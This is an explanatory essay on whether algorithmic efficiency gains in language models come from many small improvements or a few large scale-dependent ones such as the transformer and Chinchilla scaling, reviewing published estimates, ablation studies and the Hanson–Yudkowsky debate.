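# Whether algorithmic progress in AI comes from many small gains or a few large innovations

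## What algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the improvement of methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. It includes new model designs, better training procedures, and better ways of dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. By most estimates, these improvements have cut the computation needed for a given result several-fold a year, not counting the falling price of hardware. Researchers broadly agree that the savings are large but disagree about what they consist of. The answer matters for predicting how fast AI could improve if AI systems took over the search for further savings.

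Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic progress includes better training data. *AI software progress*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. A narrower definition excludes data. Most published rates of progress use the broader definition because the records they are based on don't allow researchers to separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

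### Training computation and loss

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP.

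During pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each next token of a text. The loss measures how far off those predictions are, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0, and raising that probability to 1 in 10 would lower the loss to about 2.3.

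Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. If a developer increases both in good proportion, the part of the loss above E falls roughly as a power of training computation. Plotted against computation on logarithmic axes, this reducible loss forms a roughly straight line sloping downwards. A better method has a different line, and the horizontal distance between the two lines shows how much less computation it needs to reach the same loss.

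### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an older method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer one needs 5×10^20. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because the older method needs twice the computation to match it. (AI companies often call this a compute multiplier.) Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C. This notation is useful because a single multiplier doesn't show which older method, or reference algorithm, the gain is measured against, or that the gain may vary with the amount of computation.

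Researchers usually measure the contribution of a single component by running an ablation. They take a complete recipe, remove or revert one part, train the weakened version, and see how much more computation it needs to reach a fixed loss. Multiplying the gains measured for separate components can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they studied, they got 21.7x over their older baseline, but the changes together yielded only 7.9x.

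Because gains multiply, comparing them by the amount of compute each one saves is misleading. Suppose two improvements of 10x each bring a training run down from 10^23 to 10^21 FLOP. The first saves 9×10^22 FLOP and the second saves a tenth of that, though both are equally good, and reversing their order would reverse the credit. An improvement's log share, which is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, does not depend on the order. On this measure, one improvement of 10x is worth about thirteen improvements of 1.2x, since log 10 / log 1.2 ≈ 12.6.

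Ho and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all large language models now use. They estimate its gain at 7.2x, out of a total of roughly 20,000x. On a log scale, that is about 20 percent of the total (log 7.2 / log 20,000). Their 95% interval for the transformer is wide, from 3.3x to 45.7x, which corresponds to log shares of about 12 and 39 percent.

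### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

If the new method's straight line is parallel to the old method's and further to the left, the horizontal gap between them is the same everywhere. The gain is scale-invariant, so a 2x improvement in a run on one graphics card is still a 2x improvement in a run that fills a data centre. If the new line falls more steeply, the gap widens as computation grows, and the gain is scale-dependent.

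The algebra is short. Let the reducible loss of the old method be a·C^(−p) and that of the new method b·C^(−q). Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If q is larger than p, the gain keeps rising with C for as long as the power laws hold, though slowly when the exponents are close. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.1168 for a modified architecture and 0.1113 for the standard one. With those values, the formula implies that ten times more computation raises the gain by about 11 percent, and a million times more raises it by a factor of about 1.9.

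A scale-dependent method can also perform worse than its predecessor in small runs. Ho and colleagues point out that the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, can beat the transformer at low computation. Forecasters still mostly assume the simpler case, in which the gain is the same at every scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for instance, combines algorithms and data into a single constant multiplier on training computation, and treats a multiplier that grows with scale as a variation.

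### Estimates of the overall rate

The best-known early figure comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), as Ho and colleagues recount, re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and compared how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44x, or about 1.7x a year. This measured progress directly, but only on one task and at a modest level of performance. A later statistical study of a hundred vision models, summarised in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimated the gain from better algorithms as a doubling every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

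Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with reported losses on standard English text datasets. They added "effective" parameters and "effective" data to the loss equation. Both grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and training data than it really does. After trying around 90 versions of the equation, they chose one that predicted the losses of held-out models well. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or falls roughly threefold a year.

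The much-quoted figure of 22,000x comes from extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023. (Later papers often attach it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.) Nobody has observed a saving that large, and Ho and colleagues, who call the extrapolation naive, report that they did not directly observe even a 10,000x saving in their data. Physical training computation grew about a millionfold over the same years, so by their numbers, computation accounts for about 58 percent of the combined growth on a log scale and algorithms for the rest.

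Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 use benchmark scores instead of loss, and they vary much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training computation, plus a term b for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which uses one recipe across several sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. The estimate depends heavily on k, since the LLaMA 2 value gives 4x and the LLaMA 3.1 value gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

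*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that successively reached that level with the least training computation so far. The median slope is 16× a year and a weighted average is about 60×. The paper's guess for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. These rates describe catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Later developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the method does not count the large model's computation. Some of the lines also rest on very few models. Anson Ho notes in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter that one capability level in this exercise produces a rate of 30,000× a year.

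Two other estimates are closer to the original 3x. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a regression to 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, with separate terms for the period and the developer. Progress common to all developers came to 7.5x between the first period and the last, or about 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for reaching the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That is about 2.5x a year, at what is now a very small scale.

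Ho's own best guess in the February essay is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That estimate includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The other estimates only partly capture post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because these numbers do not all measure the same quantity. "Several-fold a year" seems a fair summary, but any single figure is hard to defend.

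### What a yearly rate leaves open

Even a precise rate of algorithmic progress would not show how many innovations produced it. A total gain of 22,000x could come from fifty-five improvements of 1.2x, four improvements of 12x, or any mixture. Ho and colleagues' equation tracks progress by calendar year instead of by individual innovation, and they assumed before looking at the data that this progress was smoothly exponential. They acknowledge that their method cannot reliably estimate the size of individual innovations or separate better data from better use of data.

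Scale-dependent gains make the problem worse, because computation and time have risen together. If one innovation steepens the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, the formula above implies that its gain grows as the sixth root of computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1x a year in the training computation of notable models. At that pace, the gain over the old method would rise by about 27 percent every year, even with no further inventions. Measured against the new method, progress over the same years would be zero. It is apparently not possible to distinguish this pattern from a stream of new ideas using the historical data. Ho and colleagues also fitted versions of their model in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data nearly as well as the version they preferred. The Rosetta Stone paper had too little data to test whether gains vary with scale and assumed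 that they were constant.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection, that the estimated rate itself may be biased. Ho and colleagues assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. But some have better algorithms than others, and the quality of a laboratory's algorithms partly determines how much data and computation it chooses to use. They estimate the rate by dividing the yearly improvement in loss by how strongly loss responds to more data (or to more parameters, for which the same argument holds). If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, which makes the denominator too high and the estimated rate too low. If better algorithms instead lead laboratories to use less data, the estimated rate is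 too high.

Theory does not settle which case holds, but Whitfill offers some evidence by comparing two estimates of the exponent on data. The exponent is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means that Ho and colleagues' exponential growth rate is about nine times too high, so 3x a year would shrink to roughly 1.13x a year. This very large correction rests on one comparison, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the unobserved quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Those magnitudes depend on how much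 laboratories are assumed to differ.

Developers do seem to differ a great deal in how efficiently they use computation. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers of smaller models get up to 61 times more out of their computation than others. Their regression allows for lasting differences between companies, which removes part of the problem Whitfill raises. It does not account for differences within a company, where a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. They also find weak evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient, which would inflate estimates of progress, but the relationship is not statistically significant. To address the problem, Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher assigns the algorithm and the computation.

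### Why the composition matters for AI labour

The dispute matters more in practice now because AI systems do some AI research themselves. They are best suited to benchmark-sized tasks, which are research tasks that are short, cheap to run and scored automatically. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that human contestants spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent improvement. A company could run thousands of AI agents on a task like this because no person has to judge the results.

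How much that would achieve depends on the kind of gains available. Some economists study whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by an order of magnitude, accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether such an explosion happens in his model. Cunningham and colleagues likewise count the rate inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. But even a well-measured rate would not be enough, because if much of the past efficiency gain came from running a few old ideas on ever more computation, as Ho's essay argues, the rate overstates what additional research effort can achieve with fixed hardware.

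There are three main explanations for the saving. The first is that it came from many small gains, most of which could be found by patient trial and error. The second is that a few large innovations produced most of it, and that their benefit grew with computation. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they reconstruct, by log share, to two changes. The third explanation is better data. Beren Millidge argues for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han support it with an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

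## The case for many small gains

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the clearest statement of this view from inside an AI company in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to American ones at a much lower reported training cost, and Amodei argued that the saving was ordinary. He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds efficiency improvements, which he calls compute multipliers. Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x appear sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x come "every once in a while". He counted changes to the transformer as well as better ways of running a model on its hardware. He guessed that the total gain was about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x his team had estimated in 2020.

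### How many gains make 4x a year

Gains multiply, so their logarithms add. If a laboratory finds s small, m medium and l large gains in a year, it reaches 4x when

s·ln 1.2 + m·ln 2 + l·ln 10 = ln 4

or roughly 0.18s + 0.69m + 2.30l = 1.39. Small gains alone would have to arrive 7.6 times a year, or about once every seven weeks. Two medium gains a year would do as well, and so would a single 10x gain every twenty months. Some mixtures are:

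| Gains of 2x | Gains of 10x | Gains of 1.2x needed per year | Log share of the 1.2x gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 7.6 | 100% |
| one every two years | one every ten years | 4.4 | 58% |
| one a year | none | 3.8 | 50% |
| one a year | one every five years | 1.3 | 17% |

The second row fits Amodei's wording easily and the fourth row barely fits it, yet small gains account for most of the progress in one and very little in the other. Amodei gives the sizes of the gains but not how many there are of each size, so his statement can't settle whether most progress comes from small gains. Records that list every accepted improvement, such as those of the NanoGPT speedrun or the chess engine Stockfish, are more useful for that.

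If small gains overlapped as much as the changes that Gundlach and colleagues combined, a laboratory relying on small gains would need about eleven a year instead of 7.6.

Some people also infer small gains from the smoothness of progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5x a year. It notes that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept rising smoothly while developers shifted effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). The paper suggests the trend stayed smooth because separate improvements average out.

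A rough calculation supports the reasoning. Suppose discoveries arrive randomly and independently, and together produce average progress of 4x a year. If each is worth 1.2x, progress falls between about 2.4x and 6.6x in roughly two years out of three. If each is worth 10x, more than half of all years bring no progress. But the calculation applies to one laboratory using a fixed amount of computation. Published trends pool many laboratories, and a single scale-dependent innovation also produces smooth progress if computation grows smoothly. Redwood Research concedes in a footnote that algorithmic improvement has been "at least a bit discrete historically".

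### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights had produced most of the progress in AI, they would all fit on one short page. Anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since programmers need years of reading and experience, he concluded that lots of little insights must matter.

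Yudkowsky (1998), a writer who expected AI to progress in sudden leaps, answered that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. He agreed that small insights are important but thought big ones were equally important. His argument seems the stronger one, because the time it takes to become an expert is poor evidence of which ideas improved performance.

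The two men debated again on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008, and in person in 2011. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the dispute depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If they are large, one team might find a powerful insight, build an AI around it, and use that AI to find the next one before anybody else could. Yudkowsky based his case for large insights mostly on human minds. For example, humans dominate chimpanzees, which suggested to him that a change in a brain's design can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating knowledge through culture, and that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it.

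Hanson based his case on research into innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small innovations. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expected a single powerful improvement to it to be especially rare. He also observed that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. This observation doesn't really support small gains, because the rival explanation also predicts that old methods will work better with more computation.

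Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without human games and soon surpassed its predecessors. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in 2018 that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. The comparison is awkward for him because small earthquakes are far more common, but the few largest release most of the energy. How often gains of a given size occur doesn't determine their share of total progress, which is also the difficulty with Amodei's "frequently".

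Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. The distribution of citations has much the same shape in most academic fields, after dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, he argued, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He expected that they were not. But he acknowledged that citations might reflect how an advance ranks within its field instead of how large it is, in which case every field would show the same pattern, however lumpy its progress.

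A reader's comment under another Overcoming Bias post gives more direct evidence, from a program that won a challenge at the board game Arimaa. In a year, its developer added about 400 points to its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. The two largest changes made up about 40 percent of the total, so the record partly supports both views.

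### Oil refining and rayon

Economists have studied the same question in factories, where cost records make it easier to compare an invention with the improvements that followed. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine processes for cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil to make petrol. He divided technical progress into an alpha phase, from invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvement. Refiners spent the 1920s mostly improving and enlarging the plants they already had. Enos judged these improvements "as significant as the innovations themselves" by almost any measure except originality.

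Fluid catalytic cracking, one of the nine processes, is an even stronger case. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, a later study by Enos, it was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. Its great potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of which equalled the original idea. How much credit the original innovation gets therefore depends on when it is measured, from almost none in 1942 to possibly all of it fifty years later.

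These findings apply imperfectly to AI, because Enos's beta phase includes savings from building larger units, as well as advances borrowed from other industries and growing skill in operating the plant. The nearest equivalent of a larger unit in AI is a larger training run, which counts as more computation, not a better algorithm. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, separated technical change from economies of scale using thirty years of cost data from DuPont's rayon plants, and attributed a very high proportion of the rise in productivity to technical change. This makes it less likely that larger plants explain most industrial progress, at least in rayon.

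The refining record also suggests that small gains are a large part of progress but no substitute for new processes. Refiners virtually stopped improving each process once a new one displaced it, so every run of small improvements began with a larger innovation and ended with another. If the small improvements were "as significant" as the larger innovations, they account for roughly half the total gain.

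### Byrnes's double-counting objection

Steven Byrnes doubts that Amodei's rate describes algorithms at all. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, come to less than 10x, or about 30 percent a year. He reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000x over seven years. Better data and methods for handling longer texts might explain part of the difference, but he suspects that much of it is tuning for particular hardware. (He admits to having no experience of training language models.)

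This kind of tuning includes rewriting low-level code, dividing work among chips and storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes guesses that it might yield 20x over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3x over one that engineers had already spent months improving. The gains are limited because a chip cannot exceed its full capacity and a number cannot take up less than one bit. If a company already uses 40 percent of its chips' capacity, using the rest can bring at most another 2.5x.

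Byrnes gives two examples of how such work could be counted twice. In the first, a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because communication between them becomes harder. Its engineers then get back to 60 percent. The company might record this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but compared with the year before, it has more chips and uses the same share of their capacity. In the second example, new chips can work with lower-precision numbers, and engineers adapt the training method to use them. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, that gain may be counted as both hardware progress and algorithmic progress.

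One reply is that Amodei offered 4x as the rate at the time of writing, not as an average over seven years. If the yearly rate rose steadily on a log scale from 1.68x in 2020 to 4x in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120x. Adding two earlier years at 1.68x would bring it to about 330x, far below 3,000x. Byrnes rejects this reading because he thinks easy improvements were more plentiful in 2020. He also notes that three gains of 10x would alone produce 1,000x, but the number three is his own assumption, since Amodei gives no counts.

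A better reply is that Amodei was probably talking about cost. He defines a multiplier by the dollars needed to reach a given score and says that new generations of hardware "have the same effect". He also says the 1.68x figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. When he applies the 4x figure to DeepSeek, he treats it as a fall in cost. He reasons that a year of progress makes a model about four times cheaper, and that DeepSeek's model could be another two times cheaper because it was weaker, which gives 8x.

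If Amodei's 4x already includes better hardware, he makes no mistake in the second example. Anyone who treats the 4x as algorithmic progress alone and multiplies it by the improvement in hardware counts hardware twice. Dividing the 4x by 1.3, the yearly improvement in computation per dollar that Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, leaves about 3x for algorithms. That happens to match Ho and colleagues' estimate, though Amodei's figure is only a guess.

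The first example depends on how the 4x was calculated. The drop and recovery in chip use cancel out if Anthropic compared the cost of reaching the same score in successive years, but not if it multiplied together the gains from its engineers' discoveries. Amodei doesn't say which method he used.

The third reply is that Byrnes's estimate of less than 10x leaves too much out. One commenter on Byrnes's essay claims that the field has produced more than forty innovations and names fifteen, from recent Chinese models, that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. The comment gives a size for only one, a training method called Muon, at about 2x. It also includes evidence that supports Byrnes on a different point. In the large training runs it lists, developers used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, with no strong upward trend. Engineers were apparently working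 hard to keep chip use level as their clusters grew.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, an open-source model that matched it seven years later at about 1/600 of the cost. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the factors multiply to 100, or slightly less than 2x a year. The comparison provides little evidence about gains that appear only in larger models.

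Byrnes is probably right that 4x a year is too high for algorithmic progress alone, but even his sceptical account of progress after the transformer consists mostly of small and medium gains. His total of less than 10x includes 2x to 3x from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5x from five smaller changes together, and a guess of 2x for everything else.

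### Dividing the search among many workers

Hanson thought progress came from many small gains, and concluded that no single team would get far ahead. On Overcoming Bias, he predicted that software with human-level ability across the economy would come from a great many people and teams sharing a lot with each other. A secret discovery can transform one product, but it makes much less difference to something as broad as a national economy, or to software with a similar range of abilities.

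People who hold this view today can instead conclude that research divides well among AI workers. If small gains are plentiful and twice as many workers find twice as many, a company that found 7.6 gains of 1.2x a year would find about fifteen, and its yearly progress would rise from 4x to 16x. Human laboratories probably fall short of this because they keep secrets and so duplicate each other's work. Thousands of AI workers inside one company could share every result. A reader commenting on *Debating Yudkowsky* argued that even if insights are small, an AI researcher that produced them ten or a hundred times faster than the best human could give its owner a large advantage. Small gains would then favour whoever has the most workers, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's prediction.

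The conclusion holds only if researchers can detect each small gain separately and the gains still help when combined. Small gains are hard to detect. If reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, a 1.2x gain in compute efficiency lowers it by only about 0.9 percent. Training runs also vary by chance, so researchers may have to repeat an experiment several times to be confident of an effect that small, which takes more compute.

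## The case for a few large innovations whose benefit grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mostly at MIT, rebuilt older language models and measured how much each later change helped, to check whether there are enough small gains for a laboratory to rely on. In small models, the changes that followed the transformer added surprisingly little. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer helped much more, and its benefit grew with training computation.

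The best language models of 2012 were small recurrent networks that had trouble writing coherent sentences, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text it has processed, and the LSTM (long short-term memory) adds learned gates that control what stays in the summary. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and learns which ones matter for predicting the next.

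### Ablations on a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That is a tiny amount of computation, about 1.6×10^15 FLOP by the 6ND rule. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and recorded how much computation the weakened model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

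| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09x |
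| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05x |

No single change reached 2x, and two or three changes account for most of the benefit. These figures are uncertain. For rotary encoding, the paper cites one earlier estimate of 10 to 30 percent and another of 70 percent.

They then built a "Retro Transformer", which reverts the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. The gains from these four components, measured separately, multiply to 3.55x, but on the fitted scaling lines the modern Transformer was only 1.33x more efficient than the Retro Transformer. Multiplying 3.55x by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, about 6x, predicts a gain of 21.7x for the full path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but they measured 7.9x. The overlap between the four components' gains accounts for essentially all of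 this difference.

They explain the overlap by comparing the model to a car. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so testing it there would overstate the modern engine's advantage. Similarly, an old component may perform worse in a modern transformer than it did in the model that originally used it.

The size of the overlap depends on how they measure it, though. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted across many model sizes. A footnote gives 2.7x when they compare individual training curves instead, and 5.9x for the full path from the LSTM. On those figures the four changes overlap much less and supply about 56 percent of the total small-scale gain by log share (log 2.7 / log 5.9). So the experiments show that the total gain at this scale is small, however it is divided, but they don't really show that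 small gains are unimportant.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

To find out what happens in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both on the same web text and tuned the learning rate the same way. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of computation from 10^16 FLOP up.

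The reducible loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The lines for the modern and Retro Transformers were almost parallel, which suggests that the four later changes are scale-invariant. A separate comparison of Adam (a close relative of AdamW) with SGD gave the same result.

With p = 0.067 for the LSTM and q = 0.093 for the transformer, the formula for scale-dependent gains implies that the gain grows as C^(1 − p/q), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. In terms of the transformer's own computation, it grows with an exponent of q/p − 1, or about 0.39. If the transformer's computation increases tenfold, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much as before to match it, and the gain rises by a factor of 2.4.

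| Point of comparison | Gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9x | Fitted lines |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29x | Fitted lines |
| Computation typical of notable models in 2017 | 77x | Extrapolation |
| Computation typical of notable models in 2023 | about 1,700x | Extrapolation |

The last figure is the paper's total for 2023, excluding its allowance for mixture-of-experts models. The 77x estimate is higher than most earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated the transformer's gain at 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate was only 7.2x, although Gundlach and colleagues cite that study as giving 60x.

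### The Chinchilla correction

The second large gain in the reconstruction came from dividing computation better between the model and its training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra computation mostly on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their model Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier advice partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

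The mistake did more harm as computation grew. A developer who follows Kaplan's rule increases the amount of text too slowly, so the part of the loss that depends on it shrinks slowly and eventually makes up most of the reducible loss. The two rules roughly agree at one amount of computation. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts this amount at about 10^20 FLOP. The gain from switching rules shrinks as computation approaches that amount and grows beyond it, so the gain is scale-dependent but doesn't come from a simple change of exponent.

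Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.7x at 2023 levels of computation, and less than 10x over much of the range that developers now use. They assumed Hoffmann's equation was correct and calculated how much computation Kaplan's rule would waste. They did not train any models by Kaplan's rule, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule the developers of many older models followed.

How much credit the transformer gets depends on how developers balanced model size against training data. The experiments compared a well-proportioned early transformer with a well-proportioned LSTM, and extrapolating the results gives a gain of about 1,300x in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues divided this by 3.7 to estimate what a developer following Kaplan would have gained from the transformer, which gave 352x. If developers had used sensible proportions all along, the transformer would get credit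 for the whole 1,300x and the Chinchilla correction would get none.

### Rebuilding the total

The reconstructed gain between the LSTM and the typical notable model of 2023 is 3,360x. It is the product of three factors, apart from rounding:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7x | 16% |
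| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

On a log scale, the 352x gain makes up 72 percent of the 3,360x total (5.86 / 8.12), and the two scale-dependent changes together make up 88 percent. Everything else comes to 2.6x. Gundlach and colleagues took 2x of that from other papers as an allowance for mixture-of-experts models, which leaves only about 1.3x for all the later changes they measured.

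If the individual training curves are the better guide, and the four changes together gave a 2.7x gain while the total stayed the same, "everything else" would account for about 21 percent of the total on a log scale, so small changes would still make up less than half of the progress.

Growth with computation also accounts for less of the gain than the 88 percent suggests. The transformer was already worth 77x at 2017 levels of computation, which is 53 percent of the reconstructed 3,360x gain on a log scale. The growth of its advantage over the next six years supplied a little under 40 percent.

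### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference algorithm matters with the example of a developer who trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, using 4.1x more computation each year. Measured against an LSTM, the gain grows by 63 percent a year. (The rounded exponents above would give slightly more, about 73 percent.) Measured against a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, the gain stays at 2x, so its growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct because the developer's methods stay the same and only the LSTM falls further behind as computation grows.

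The same reasoning limits how much of recent progress the transformer can explain. Epoch AI's essay points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look very different as algorithms. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. The essay offers scale dependence and better data as two explanations for rates this high. But both models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cannot explain any of the difference between them.

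Without the transformer, the reconstructed gains are 3.7x from Chinchilla proportions and 2.6x from everything else, which multiply to about 10x over the six years to 2023, or less than 1.5x a year. If methods have improved several-fold a year since 2017, most of the improvement must come from something these experiments left out or underestimated.

### Progress at a fixed amount of computation

Forethought estimated how much progress there would have been if training runs had never grown. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gave a total efficiency gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025. Using figures from that paper but holding computation at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought puts the gain at 155x. The doubling time for efficiency rises from about 7 months to about 13.

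The first version of the paper gave a much lower figure, 20x at 10^18 FLOP, which is less than its estimate of 32x from ten years of hardware progress. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own experiments. Epoch AI reports that the same version found a gain of 26x at only 3×10^16 FLOP, and a gain that rises with computation should be larger at 10^18. Forethought's number seems more consistent with the fitted lines.

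Even the 13-month doubling time makes progress look steadier than it was, because nearly all of the 155x comes from replacing the LSTM. Without that switch and the Chinchilla correction, the reconstruction has only the 2.6x from everything else over eight years, which is a doubling about every six years.

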